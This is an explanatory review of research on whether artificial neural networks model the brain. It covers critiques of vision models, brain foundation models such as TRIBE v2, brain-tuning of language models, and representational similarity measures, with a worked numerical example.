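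In another of their examples, networks learned to accurately predict orbits generated from Newton's laws but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned the laws. Serre and Pavlick compare such models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well from a false theory that they move in circles upon circles. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* adds that Newton's theory barely improved the accuracy of those predictions. Its advantage was that one law covered orbits, falling apples and tides. The objection in these examples is that a model can predict familiar cases without capturing the mechanism, whereas a model that has captured it should also predict what happens in new situations.

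Serre and Pavlick want researchers to work out how a network produces its predictions, connect this to theories of the brain, and test the consequences experimentally. They warn that without these steps, science replaces one black box with another of comparable complexity. One testable consequence comes from language models, where adding an "antonym" vector to a model's activity can change its output from "good" to "bad", and such vectors work across contexts. If human concepts are organised similarly, linear operations on brain activity should recover the same relations between meanings. Serre and Pavlick think such tests would be instructive even if the brain works differently. They do not expect larger models and datasets alone to lead to the brain's mechanisms, because those mechanisms also depend on evolution and development.

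### Replies to the sceptics

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the final version of *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) with commentaries and a response. In one commentary, Golan, Taylor and colleagues argue that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about the brain, so the failures of particular networks cannot refute the whole class. Networks can approximate any dynamical system, including the brain. But if networks can imitate any mechanism, their general success is not evidence for any particular mechanism.

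Golan and colleagues also reject the choice between benchmarks and controlled experiments. They want models that can account for both, because controlled experiments may miss what makes natural vision difficult and benchmarks may fail to separate competing mechanisms. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) likewise value networks as a general framework for studying the whole landscape of representations along with individual phenomena. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, look to training data and learning algorithms for a remedy.

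DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, who include developers of Brain-Score, argue that networks are the leading models because critics offer no better alternative that works on arbitrary images. They have begun turning the psychological findings into benchmarks. On one test of shape perception, some networks already scored within the noise ceiling of the human data. They also point out that the studies of same-or-different judgements and random images collected no human data to compare with the networks. This criticism is fair, although few people would expect a human to memorise a million random images.

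In their response, Bowers and colleagues deny that they proposed abandoning networks. One of the four approaches they recommend is to modify existing networks until they explain the psychological findings. But they do not accept that a model of vision must be able to process photographs. JIM, a neural network from 1992, recognises only simple line drawings, yet unlike current image networks, it accounts for people's sensitivity to the relations between parts.

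Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, propose a different standard of judgement, taken from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A research programme has a core of assumptions that its members do not test directly and a "belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they do test and revise. The core of the programme that Doerig and colleagues call neuroconnectionism is the idea that artificial neural networks are a suitable language for theories of brain computation. The belt contains specific claims about architectures, training data, objectives and learning rules.

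A theory T predicts an observation O only together with auxiliary hypotheses A₁ to Aₙ. If O fails to occur, the logic is:

If T and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O. Not O. Therefore, not T, or not A₁, or … or not Aₙ.

Researchers have a legitimate reason to avoid the modus tollens that Guest and Martin describe, because a network's failure on adversarial images may refute only an auxiliary hypothesis. When planets strayed from the orbits that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and considered whether an unseen planet was responsible. Similarly, a network's preference for texture might come from its training photographs.

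To stop such excuses from continuing forever, Lakatos distinguished progressive programmes, which generate new predictions that are sometimes confirmed, from degenerating ones, which keep corroborating much the same ideas. Doerig and colleagues judge neuroconnectionism to be highly progressive. The discovery of texture bias gives this some support, because it led to training methods that make networks rely more on shape. But in an experiment that Bowers and colleagues cite, networks trained to prefer shape went back to using other features when they learned new objects.

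By Lakatos's standard, one failed experiment or one high score is not enough to refute or vindicate the programme. Mineault reports ten years of flat scores for high-level vision. These count against the programme in that area, unless networks have meanwhile produced new predictions about the brain that experiments confirmed.

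## The view that networks are useful instruments, and the models trained on brain recordings

On the third view, a network that predicts brain activity is a useful instrument whether or not it shares the brain's mechanisms. Researchers can show a network any number of stimuli, change any part of it and then undo the change, which they can't do with a person in a scanner. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* gives a medical example. A model might identify which neurons a device should stimulate to move a brain out of a diseased state, even if nobody understands how the model finds them.

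People who see networks as instruments can accept most of what the sceptics say, because an instrument only has to be accurate where people use it. But researchers most want predictions for situations that nobody has recorded yet, and a model that predicts well only because two features go together in films will fail on stimuli that separate them. The sceptics' worry about correlated features therefore also applies to whether the instrument is reliable.

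### The debate over explanation and the body

Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars to train networks directly on brain recordings, hoping the networks will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink released or began building such models in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Stanford's planned model of the human brain depends on data that will take scientists five years to collect. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether the model is feasible and what it would be good for.

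In a November 2026 debate about this approach with the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton, Mineault argued for treating convergence as the default. They discussed whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation also requires a model of the body. On his account, predictive models contribute to explanation because they show where networks and brains diverge.

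Three months earlier, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) had published an experiment that bears on the second question. *The digital sphinx* connected the wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body. The worm's neurons received the fly's sensory signals, and a separate artificial network learned by trial and error to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although a worm has no legs and its wiring evolved for a different kind of movement. The trained network presumably made up for whatever the worm's wiring lacked. Researchers usually keep the mapping in an encoding model linear to avoid the same problem.

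Brunton and colleagues call their creation biologically meaningless and conclude that realistic behaviour does not require realistic biology. They still think virtual animals can help experimenters, provided that the parts and their connections come from real biology.

Others argue that brain models without bodies leave out too much. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* points out that nervous systems and bodies evolved together. CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* argues that a network can reproduce large-scale recordings of neural activity without explaining how behaviour arises from the loop between brain, body and environment. A model could in principle learn the body's effects from enough data, but *Why neural foundation models work* questions whether this is practical, because those effects vary with attention, engagement, bodily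 state and perhaps a lifetime of experience.

One alternative is to join a model of the nervous system to a simulated body. *The embodied brain* (2026) describes how researchers can then replay recorded behaviour in the simulation and read off variables that the experiment did not measure. Whether a model needs a body probably depends on its purpose. Explaining how an animal walks requires one, but studying how visual cortex responds to photographs while a person lies still does not.

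### Networks as model organisms

Mariya Toneva, who compares language models with the brain, proposes a way to learn from networks without assuming that they work like brains. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) contrasts pretrained networks with traditional computational models. Researchers build the mechanism they want to test into a traditional model, whereas a pretrained network's mechanisms emerge during training and nobody knows in advance what they are. A network is in this respect more like a mouse or a fruit fly, which biologists also did not design. Biologists study such animals by finding out how they work, intervening, and checking which findings carry over to humans.

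Her main example is the puzzle of why language models trained only on written text can predict activity in auditory cortex, including areas that process basic features of speech. Toneva and her colleagues suspected that word length was the reason. Words with more letters usually have more speech sounds, so a network that represents the number of letters can predict the responses of a brain area that tracks the sounds. When they located and disrupted the information about word length inside a language model, the model could no longer predict activity in auditory cortex.

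This is a real example of the sceptics' problem with shape and texture. Intervening on the network solved it, which prediction scores alone would not have done. Toneva warns, however, that her team noticed the problem only because neuroscientists already understand auditory cortex fairly well. In a less familiar area, researchers might not think to check for the equivalent of word length.

### What changes when a network learns from the brain

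Daniel Yamins, one of the originators of goal-driven modelling, compared it with training on brain recordings in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, a Stanford podcast with Weiler. If a network trained on a task resembles the brain, that suggests the theory that the task shaped the brain. Training a network directly on brain recordings gives a closer fit but no such theory. Yamins likened the change to moving from a theoretical science to an empirical one.

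A high score from a network trained on brain data is not independent evidence for convergence, because its developers trained it to predict the brain. The interesting results are predictions about things missing from the training data, such as other people, new kinds of stimuli or anatomy.

Such models may work across individuals because much brain activity consists of collective patterns spread over many neurons. When monkeys compare two stimuli shown one after the other, for example, the same prefrontal neurons take part in patterns that carry both what each stimulus was and when it came. Similar patterns appear in different animals doing the same thing, and experimenters can often recover them from different subsets of neurons. According to *Why neural foundation models work*, this is why a network can pool recordings from many brains. Some researchers want to pool much more data, and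 call for shared global archives of neural recordings in The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity*.

### TRIBE v2

Meta released TRIBE v2 in March 2026 as a successor to the model of film and television viewing that won a 2025 prediction contest. It predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text. Three pretrained networks with fixed weights, one for each type of input, produce embeddings, and an eight-layer transformer combines them. A final linear step, with separate settings for each person, then predicts activity once per second at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain.

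TRIBE v2 was trained on 452 hours of fMRI from 25 people, four of whom supplied 269 of those hours. The published totals are larger because they include another 695 people, recorded for about an hour each, whose data served to test the model on new brains. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) refers to a dataset of more than 700 volunteers, and the paper by d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, gives a total of 1,118 hours from 720 people.

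In the first test, d'Ascoli and colleagues had the model predict the average response of each group of new people without giving it any of their data. In every dataset, the model's predictions correlated with the group average more strongly than most individuals' recordings did. The best result came from 176 people who watched film clips in a 7-tesla scanner. The model's correlation with their average was about 0.4, twice that of the median person.

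For a preliminary estimate of how a group will respond to a film, TRIBE v2 is a better guide than a scan of one typical volunteer. This does not mean that the model captures more about the brain than a brain does, because noise and individual differences lower each person's correlation with the group. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only about 16% of the variance in the group average, before any correction for the noise ceiling.

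d'Ascoli and colleagues then adapted the model to individuals by briefly training it on half of each person's recordings, at most an hour. It scored two to four times as high as a linear encoding model trained from scratch on the same person. This comparison shows the value of previous training on other brains, particularly when there is little data from the person of interest.

In their most ambitious tests, d'Ascoli and colleagues used TRIBE v2 to simulate a set of classic experiments. Neuroscientists often locate a brain function by subtracting the response to one type of stimulus from the response to another, which gives a contrast map. The team fed the model the stimuli from the original experiments and compared its contrast maps with the averages from real participants. In the vision experiments, images appeared for one second every eight seconds, unlike in a film. The predicted response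 still peaked about five seconds after each image, as the slow blood response should, and the maps correctly located the areas that respond most strongly to faces, places, bodies and written characters.

For the language experiments, the researchers converted text to speech and gave the model both the text and the audio. The model correctly located the difference between responses to speech and to other sounds in language areas. It also predicted that the left side of the brain would respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of words, and that Broca's area, a frontal language region, would be more active for complex sentences than for simple ones.

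These results partly meet the demand for controlled experiments, because the stimuli isolate particular features and differ in form from the training material. But the findings were all well established already, and a model could learn where the brain responds to faces, places and speech from films, which contain plenty of each. The word-list result is more impressive, since people in films rarely recite unrelated words. A harder test would be to predict the outcome of a new experiment before running it.

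Meta says researchers can use the model to test theories without human subjects. The evidence better supports using it to screen possible experiments before booking scanner time, which d'Ascoli and colleagues also suggest. They acknowledge that the model treats the brain as a passive observer and omits touch, smell and balance. It also does not cover childhood development or disease.

### The digital twin of mouse visual cortex

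A "digital twin" is a simulation fitted closely enough to a particular system to stand in for it in experiments. In 2025, Andreas Tolias of Stanford and colleagues built one for the visual cortex of mice. They imaged the activity of neurons there while the mice watched hours of action films, including *Mad Max*, then trained a network to predict that activity from the films. The twin predicts how the neurons will respond to new videos and images. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*, compares it to a flight simulator in which scientists can practise experiments.

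Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function* reports that the twin also predicts anatomical features such as a neuron's type and location. In models of this kind, all the neurons share a set of learned activity patterns, and each neuron has its own weights that describe how it draws on them. From these weights, researchers have predicted fairly well which visual area a mouse neuron came from, and have distinguished as many as 11 types of excitatory cell, according to *Why neural foundation models work*.

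The anatomical predictions are stronger evidence than a good fit to more films would be, because they concern a different kind of fact. They suggest that the fitted weights capture real differences between neurons, but they don't establish that the twin computes its responses as the cortex does. Weiler describes the twin as a digital copy of the algorithm that the mouse visual cortex appears to be running, which goes further than this evidence supports. In the same interview, Yamins avoids saying that networks and brains perform similar computations, because researchers disagree about what that would mean.

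Yamins hopes that a model of the whole human brain, which did not exist when he gave the interview, will eventually help doctors. They might use it to choose images or sounds that reveal signs of epilepsy or depression, to compare drugs, or to decide where to aim the magnetic pulses that some clinics use to treat depression. These uses would need more than films as training data, because a model fitted only to responses to sights and sounds has no recorded examples of what a magnetic pulse or a drug does to the brain.

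### Compressing a model until people can read it

An accurate model can be as hard to understand as the brain. *Why neural foundation models work* recalls a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers make a map as large and detailed as their empire, and nobody has any use for it. Serre and Pavlick similarly warn about replacing one black box with another.

Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, built small models that predict the responses of neurons in macaque V4, a middle stage of the ventral stream. They first alternated between recording neurons and training a network, adapting the experiment as the model developed. The resulting network had 60 million parameters and predicted the neurons' responses well. They then compressed it into models of comparable accuracy with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer.

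The compact models were small enough to examine. Their early stages used similar filters, which detect simple local patterns in an image. The models differed in how they then combined the filters' outputs, a step that Cowley and colleagues call consolidation. A shared set of simple detectors can therefore produce neurons with very different preferences. The team traced consolidation in a model of a neuron that responds to dots and derived a hypothesis about the circuit that makes real V4 neurons prefer dots.

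Models of V1 and IT could also be heavily compressed, so the result is not specific to V4. It undermines the idea that predicting a single neuron requires a huge network, although the compact V4 models were derived from a large one. It does not show that the brain uses the same mechanism as the compact models. But the dot hypothesis is specific enough for experimenters to refute, unlike a network with 60 million unexplained parameters.

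### Brain-tuning

Instead of building a new model of the brain, researchers can adjust an existing network to make it more similar to the brain. Toneva calls this brain-tuning when the recordings come from a natural activity, such as listening to an audiobook. The procedure for a language model in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) runs as follows:

1. The researchers take a pretrained model and fMRI recordings of people reading a story.
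2. They give the model the same text. For each brain scan, they average the embeddings of the words that appeared during it, and add the averages for the five preceding scans to allow for the delay in the blood response.
3. A linear layer, the brain-mapping head, predicts the response of each voxel from these embeddings.
4. Training brings the predictions closer to the recordings by adjusting the language model as well as the head, unlike in an ordinary encoding model.
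5. A second training objective preserves the model's ability to predict words.

The quantity that training minimises combines the two objectives:

L = 0.1 × L_words + 10 × L_brain

L_words is the usual word-prediction error, and L_brain is the negative of the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses, so a higher correlation gives a lower loss.

Toneva reports that brain-tuned speech models better predict the brain activity of new people listening to new stories, and that word length alone does not explain the improvement. The order of processing across their layers also matches the brain's hierarchy more closely. Merlin and Toneva cite earlier work in which brain-tuning a speech model significantly improved its performance on tasks that depend on meaning.

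*RABBiT* (2026) presents a model that uses brain-tuning to predict responses to speech in new people, with little or no data from them. In recordings of people listening to stories, it outperformed TRIBE v2 in visual areas of the brain. Neither model received video, which made the comparison fair in one respect, but RABBiT still had an advantage because it specialises in speech. TRIBE v2 was trained to use video, sound and text together, and the testers had to fill its video input with zeros, though its training had included missing inputs. The result favours RABBiT for studies of listening but is little evidence of which model is better for films.

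### Training language models to predict the brain badly

If brain-tuning helps a language model, making the model less similar to the brain might harm it. Merlin and Toneva tested this with three small language models: BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They used brain recordings from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from the radio programme *The Moth Radio Hour*. They call the models made less similar to the brain "brain-misaligned".

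The method trains the brain-mapping head to predict the recordings as well as it can, and trains the language model to make that prediction harder. It does this with a "gradient reversal layer", which flips the sign of the training signal as it passes from the head into the language model. The language model also continues to be trained on predicting words. The brain loss here uses the squared correlation because training could otherwise produce a strong negative correlation, which would be just as informative about the brain as a positive one.

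Such training could damage a model for reasons unrelated to the brain. As a control, Merlin and Toneva trained other copies the same way but shuffled the brain scans so that they no longer matched the text. They compared a pair of models only if the two predicted words about equally well and the misaligned one was significantly worse at predicting the brain. With BERT and *Harry Potter*, the models for six of the eight participants met these conditions.

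They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. Each test measured how well a simple classifier could predict a linguistic property, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, from the model's embeddings. A model won on a dataset if its advantage over the other was statistically significant.

Overall, the control models won significantly more often than the misaligned ones. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama on both sets of recordings. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055), and the results with *The Moth Radio Hour* were inconsistent because training had removed less of the brain-related information. The losses were most noticeable in grammar and meaning, but when Merlin and Toneva averaged over all the models and recordings, the difference was not significant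 in any single area of language.

Win rates record how often one model beats another, not by how much, so a small but consistent loss can look the same as a large one. Language areas of the brain respond to grammar and meaning, so removing whatever predicts their activity from a language model probably removes information about grammar and meaning too. This narrower explanation fits the experiment better than Merlin and Toneva's conclusion that a model needs brain similarity to keep its linguistic competence. The control can't rule it out, because shuffled scans contain almost no information about the text for training to remove. A stronger control would remove an equal amount of linguistic information that does not predict brain activity.

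Merlin and Toneva also brain-tuned the same three models, and the tuned versions beat the controls in every setting. This comparison is flawed because only the controls were trained with the reversed signal, which may have harmed them and so explain some of the difference. With GPT-2 and *Harry Potter*, the tuned models won significantly more often on language tasks, even though brain similarity was significantly higher for only two of the eight participants. The tuned models also did better than the original pretrained models in most settings, but not all.

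## Whether the verdict depends on the similarity measure

The same brain and network can score near 0 on one similarity measure and 1 on another. Each measure ignores certain differences between the systems, and what a high score is evidence for depends on which differences it ignores.

### The main measures

Every measure starts with the same tables as an encoding model, X for the network and Y for the brain. Researchers first subtract each column's average. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) orders the common measures by how flexibly each lets one system map onto the other.

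Linear predictivity, the most flexible measure, is the score of an encoding model, averaged over neurons. The score does not change under any reversible linear mixing of the network's units, even one that stretches their activity a hundredfold in one direction. With a ridge penalty, this is only approximately true, because the penalty discourages the large weights that weakly active units need. Features that the brain lacks barely lower the score, since the regression can give them a weight of zero.

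RSA involves no regression. The researcher lists the distances between the responses to every pair of stimuli, once for the network (D_X) and once for the brain (D_Y), and correlates the lists:

RSA = corr(D_X, D_Y)

RSA with straight-line distances gives the same result if the activity is rotated, reflected, uniformly scaled, or shifted equally for all responses, but stretching the activity in one direction can change the result. Many studies instead define the distance between two responses as one minus their correlation across units.

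Linear CKA ignores the same transformations as RSA with straight-line distances:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between units and neurons, so the directions with the most variance dominate the result.

Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection R:

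d = min over R of ‖Y − XR‖

Researchers add columns of zeros to the smaller table until both tables have the same number of columns. If they also scale both tables to a norm of 1, the distance ignores overall scale as well.

The strictest measures compare individual units. One-to-one matching pairs each unit with a single neuron and averages the correlations for the best pairing, which requires equal numbers of units and neurons. Soft matching removes this requirement by letting a unit divide its match among several neurons:

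soft matching score = max over P of Σ P_ij corr(x_i, y_j)

P_ij is the share of the match assigned to unit i and neuron j. With n units and m neurons, each unit's shares add up to 1/n and each neuron's to 1/m. Reordering the units or changing a unit's scale or offset doesn't change the score, but mixing units together usually lowers it. Matching therefore tests for strong alignment, while linear predictivity tests only for weak alignment. In Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, strong alignment follows from weak alignment at adjacent layers.

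### A worked example

Suppose four pictures show an animal on a light background, an animal on a dark one, a tool on a light one and a tool on a dark one. A recorded neuron's responses to them are x = (1, 1, −1, −1), which separate animals from tools. Let z = (1, −1, 1, −1) represent the background. Network A has two units, with responses x and 10z. Network B has units with responses 10x and z, so it carries the same information as A but responds more strongly to the animal–tool difference than to the background, the reverse of A.

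| Measure | Network A (x, 10z) | Network B (10x, z) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward predictivity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reverse predictivity of each unit | 1.00 and 0.00 | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| Linear CKA | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| RSA, straight-line distances | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is best, 1.41 worst) | 1.34 | 0.10 |
| Soft matching | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Forward predictivity is perfect for both networks because each has a unit proportional to x. This means only that a linear readout of each network can recover the difference between animals and tools. In the reverse direction, the neuron perfectly predicts the category unit but does not predict the background unit at all, so half of the units have no counterpart in the recording.

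For network A, the neuron's products with the two units are 4 and 0, so the numerator of CKA is 4² = 16. The denominator is 4 × √(4² + 400²), or about 1,600, so CKA is 0.01. For network B, the products are 40 and 0, the numerator is 1,600, and CKA is almost exactly 1. CKA mainly reflects whether most of the variance in both systems comes from the same distinction, and in network A, 99% of the variance comes from the background.

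The RSA score for network A is negative because the distances partly reverse between the neuron and the network. Two animals produce identical responses in the neuron but lie 20 apart in the network, while an animal and a tool on the same background are only 2 apart in the network. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) also reports zero or negative RSA scores in real data, between language models that read image captions and the early visual areas of people who saw the images.

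Soft matching gives 0.50 for both networks because it splits the neuron's match equally between a unit that matches perfectly and an unrelated one. Depending on the measure, a researcher could truthfully report that network A matches the neuron perfectly, half matches it or hardly matches it at all.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Forward predictivity, the usual measure for the ventral stream, does not penalise a network for features that the brain lacks. In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026), Muzellec and Kar ran the regression in both directions between image networks and macaque IT. They used 1,320 natural or realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, on varied backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations, according to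 York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). An earlier conference abstract from the project, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 sites in two monkeys.

Networks with high forward predictivity explained about 50% of the variance in responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, but many of their units could not be predicted from the neurons. The two monkeys' neurons, by contrast, predicted each other equally well. Muzellec and Kar call the units that can be predicted well from IT "common" and the others "unique". The common units also predicted human behaviour better than the unique ones.

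Kar concludes that models which fail in the reverse direction are not good hypotheses about the brain. That is right if the hypothesis is that a whole layer is equivalent to IT. The failure does not rule out the weaker claim that the layer contains IT's features, and some of the unique units might have counterparts in other visual areas. The link to behaviour suggests that the distinction between common and unique units matters, but there may be a simple reason for the link. IT neurons carry a lot of information about object identity, so the units they predict best may be those most useful for recognising objects.

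### Whether unequal numbers explain the asymmetry

A network layer can have thousands of units, while experimenters record from a few hundred sites in IT. In the worked example, the brain might contain a second neuron that responds to the background but that the electrodes missed. Recording it would raise the reverse predictivity of the background unit from 0 to 1 without any change in the brain or the network. The reverse score depends on how many independent dimensions the units have compared with the neurons available to predict them. The number of units alone doesn't affect it, because the score is an average and copying every unit ten times would leave it unchanged.

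Muzellec and Kar's main evidence against this explanation is the comparison between monkeys. If the recorded sites were too few to capture most of what IT represents, they should also be poor predictors of the other monkey's neurons. The level of prediction between monkeys is more informative than its symmetry, because two small samples of similar size could predict each other equally badly. Neurons are also noisier than network units, which usually respond identically every time, and this makes neurons worse predictors unless the analysis corrects for it.

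A more direct test would be to add neurons gradually and see whether reverse predictivity levels off below forward predictivity. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) also recommends mapping in both directions, and lists the effect of recording only some of the neurons as a question for future work.

### Effective dimensionality

Some of the asymmetry may come from the way networks spread their variance. Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance in a set of responses, and the variances along them, from largest to smallest, form the eigenvalue spectrum λ₁, λ₂, and so on. Effective dimensionality summarises the spectrum in one number:

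ED = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Two directions with equal variance give an ED of 2. Network A in the worked example also has two directions, but their variances are in the ratio 100 to 1, so its ED is only 101²/(100² + 1²), or 1.02.

*High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) measured effective dimensionality (ED) in 568 layers of image networks, mostly ResNets. Layers with higher ED better predicted responses to held-out images in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex and human object-selective cortex. The relation also held among layers at the same depth, which all have the same number of units, and among untrained networks alone. It appeared with representational similarity analysis (RSA) too, so the flexibility of regression can't fully explain it.

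Chance partly explains why networks with higher effective dimensionality (ED) predict brain areas better. A network with one strong dimension can predict a brain area only if that dimension is the right one, while a network with hundreds can succeed if some of them overlap with the brain's. Elmoznino and Bonner's simulations predict this advantage even if the brain's own representation is low-dimensional. A high forward score may therefore reflect the network's many dimensions more than a close resemblance to the brain. Elmoznino and Bonner also found that layers with higher ED were better at learning new object categories from a few examples.

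Reverse predictivity should show the opposite trend, since extra dimensions in the network leave more to predict from the brain recordings. In many networks, λ_i falls roughly as i^−α, so a larger α means fewer dimensions hold most of the variance. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested for this trend by training an image network with an added penalty for deviating from a chosen α. They compared one of its layers with 168 recording sites in macaque IT. In the networks with the steepest spectra, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29% of the variance, and ED fell.

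Kostousov and colleagues combine the forward score F and the reverse score R into a single index that penalises imbalance:

2FR / (F + R)

This index rose from about 20% to 31%. Solving the formula for F shows that forward predictivity fell from roughly half the variance or more to about a third, which seems larger than the modest loss the paper describes. The penalty thus made the two directions more equal partly by making the network worse at predicting the brain.

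The numbers of sites and units did not change, so they alone cannot determine the size of the asymmetry. But the result doesn't rule out undersampling, because a few hundred sites can also predict a lower-dimensional network more easily. The result also comes from one layer of one kind of network.

There is evidence that effective dimensionality (ED) does not explain the scores in general. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of human vision, human hearing and rodent navigation in which it did not account for them. In reply to one of these studies, Elmoznino and Bonner argue that ED is comparable only between networks of similar architecture, because design choices such as normalisation change the spectrum independently of learning. They averaged each feature over all positions in the image before computing ED, and found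 a weaker relation between ED and the scores without this averaging.

### The reply from layer order

In many studies, early network layers best match early sensory areas and deeper layers best match later ones. This pattern suggests that higher effective dimensionality (ED) doesn't always mean a better score. If it did, a deep layer would usually predict every brain area best, because ED tended to increase with depth in Elmoznino and Bonner's networks.

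Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found this order with RSA in people looking at photographs. Early visual areas matched the shallowest layers best, and areas on the side of the brain that respond to bodies and movement matched the deepest. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* reports a similar order in 15 sound networks, with both regression and RSA. The order disappeared when the researchers shuffled each network's trained weights, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

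The order is strong evidence that scores reflect which features a layer has, as well as how many. But the best layer for a given brain region depends on the measure. In the sound networks, regression and RSA agreed only weakly on that layer (R² = 0.21), although each measure was consistent across two datasets (R² = 0.87 and 0.94). *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) reports that the order is also clearer in AlexNet, an early image network, than in the later ResNet and vision transformer designs.

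Dimensionality could also contribute to the order. Elmoznino and Bonner suggest that the best effective dimensionality may differ between brain areas and may increase along the visual hierarchy. Deeper layers would then match later areas better partly because they have higher effective dimensionality.

### Testing the measures on known differences

One way to choose between similarity measures is to test them where the right answer is known. Wu and colleagues compared 35 image networks that were trained on the same images but differed in architecture and training method. A good measure should rate pairs of networks from the same family as more similar than pairs from different families. Wu and colleagues summarised this separation as d′, the difference between the two average similarities divided by the typical spread of the similarities.

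In separating the families, RSA scored 3.95, linear CKA 3.91 and soft matching 3.59, while linear predictivity did less well. The measures showed the same general pattern in distinguishing ten visual regions in fMRI recordings from four people. Combining the measures produced a clearer separation than any single one.

Thobani and colleagues reached a different conclusion about soft matching and regression. They propose comparing networks with brains using the "inter-animal transform class", the strictest set of functions that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. In simulated networks, mice and people, soft matching was worse than ridge regression at predicting responses in the same area of another individual. It was also worse at distinguishing areas, because it often failed to show that two samples came from the same one.

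The disagreement may come from the type of regression. Wu and colleagues fitted their linear mappings without a penalty on large weights, which makes overfitting more likely when there are many voxels and few images. This could have made linear predictivity look worse than it is. The brain data probably do not explain the disagreement, because both teams used fMRI responses to 1,000 images from the same public dataset.

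The direction of prediction also mattered. Thobani and colleagues studied a network trained to keep units with similar responses close together, as they are in visual cortex. Forward regression hardly distinguished it from networks without this constraint. Reverse regression gave it clearly higher scores and separated the networks more than soft matching did. The weakness of linear predictivity may therefore come from using it in only one direction rather than from the linear mapping itself.

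*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) used repeated scans to find the reproducible dimensions of a person's brain response, then checked which of them each network recovered. Networks with nearly identical forward scores differed in which of these dimensions they recovered. This kind of analysis could complement the search for universal dimensions, which many networks share.

### Matched decoding without matched encoding

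RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance have a different limitation, which is that they cannot detect rotations. Suppose one population has a neuron that responds to category (x) and another that responds to background (z), while both neurons in a second population respond to mixtures of the two, (x + z)/√2 and (x − z)/√2. The second population is a rotation of the first, so CKA and RSA are exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. Soft matching detects the difference and gives 0.71.

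Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced a difference of this kind in trained networks. They use "decoding" to mean what can be read out from the whole population, and "encoding" to mean how responses are organised across individual neurons. This sense of "encoding" is different from the one in "encoding model", which is a regression. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave some of them a second objective that pushed units to specialise in single digits. All the networks classified about 98.5% of the digits correctly.

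The specialised networks scored almost the same as the ordinary ones on RSA (0.961 against 0.958) and CKA (0.976 for both), but a measure of how units group by their responses fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks also used more separate pathways for each digit and coped slightly worse with heavy blurring. In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough for decoding scores near the ceiling. A high score may therefore provide little information about how the other 95% are organised.

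This clearly shows that these measures cannot establish shared circuits. It is weaker evidence that capable networks and brains differ in this way, because Bertram and colleagues created the difference deliberately and used an easy task. The contravariance principle predicts that easy tasks allow more varied solutions. They also did not test soft matching, which is sensitive to the responses of individual units.

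### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Whichever measure researchers choose, they need to decide how much similarity is enough. Feather and colleagues propose that a model should differ from a brain no more than brains differ from each other. They call this standard the NeuroAI Turing Test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's behaviour is distinguishable from a person's. A complete model of an organism would have to match its behaviour as well as its internal activity.

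For a chosen measure M, the researcher collects two sets of distances:

Δ_organism = {M(X_i, X_j)} for every pair of different individuals i and j

Δ_model = {M(X_m, X_i)} for the model m and every individual i

Researchers must first correct the distances between the model and individuals, and those between individuals, for noise. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger. This standard differs from the noise ceiling because a second animal usually predicts the first less well than repeated recordings from the first animal would.

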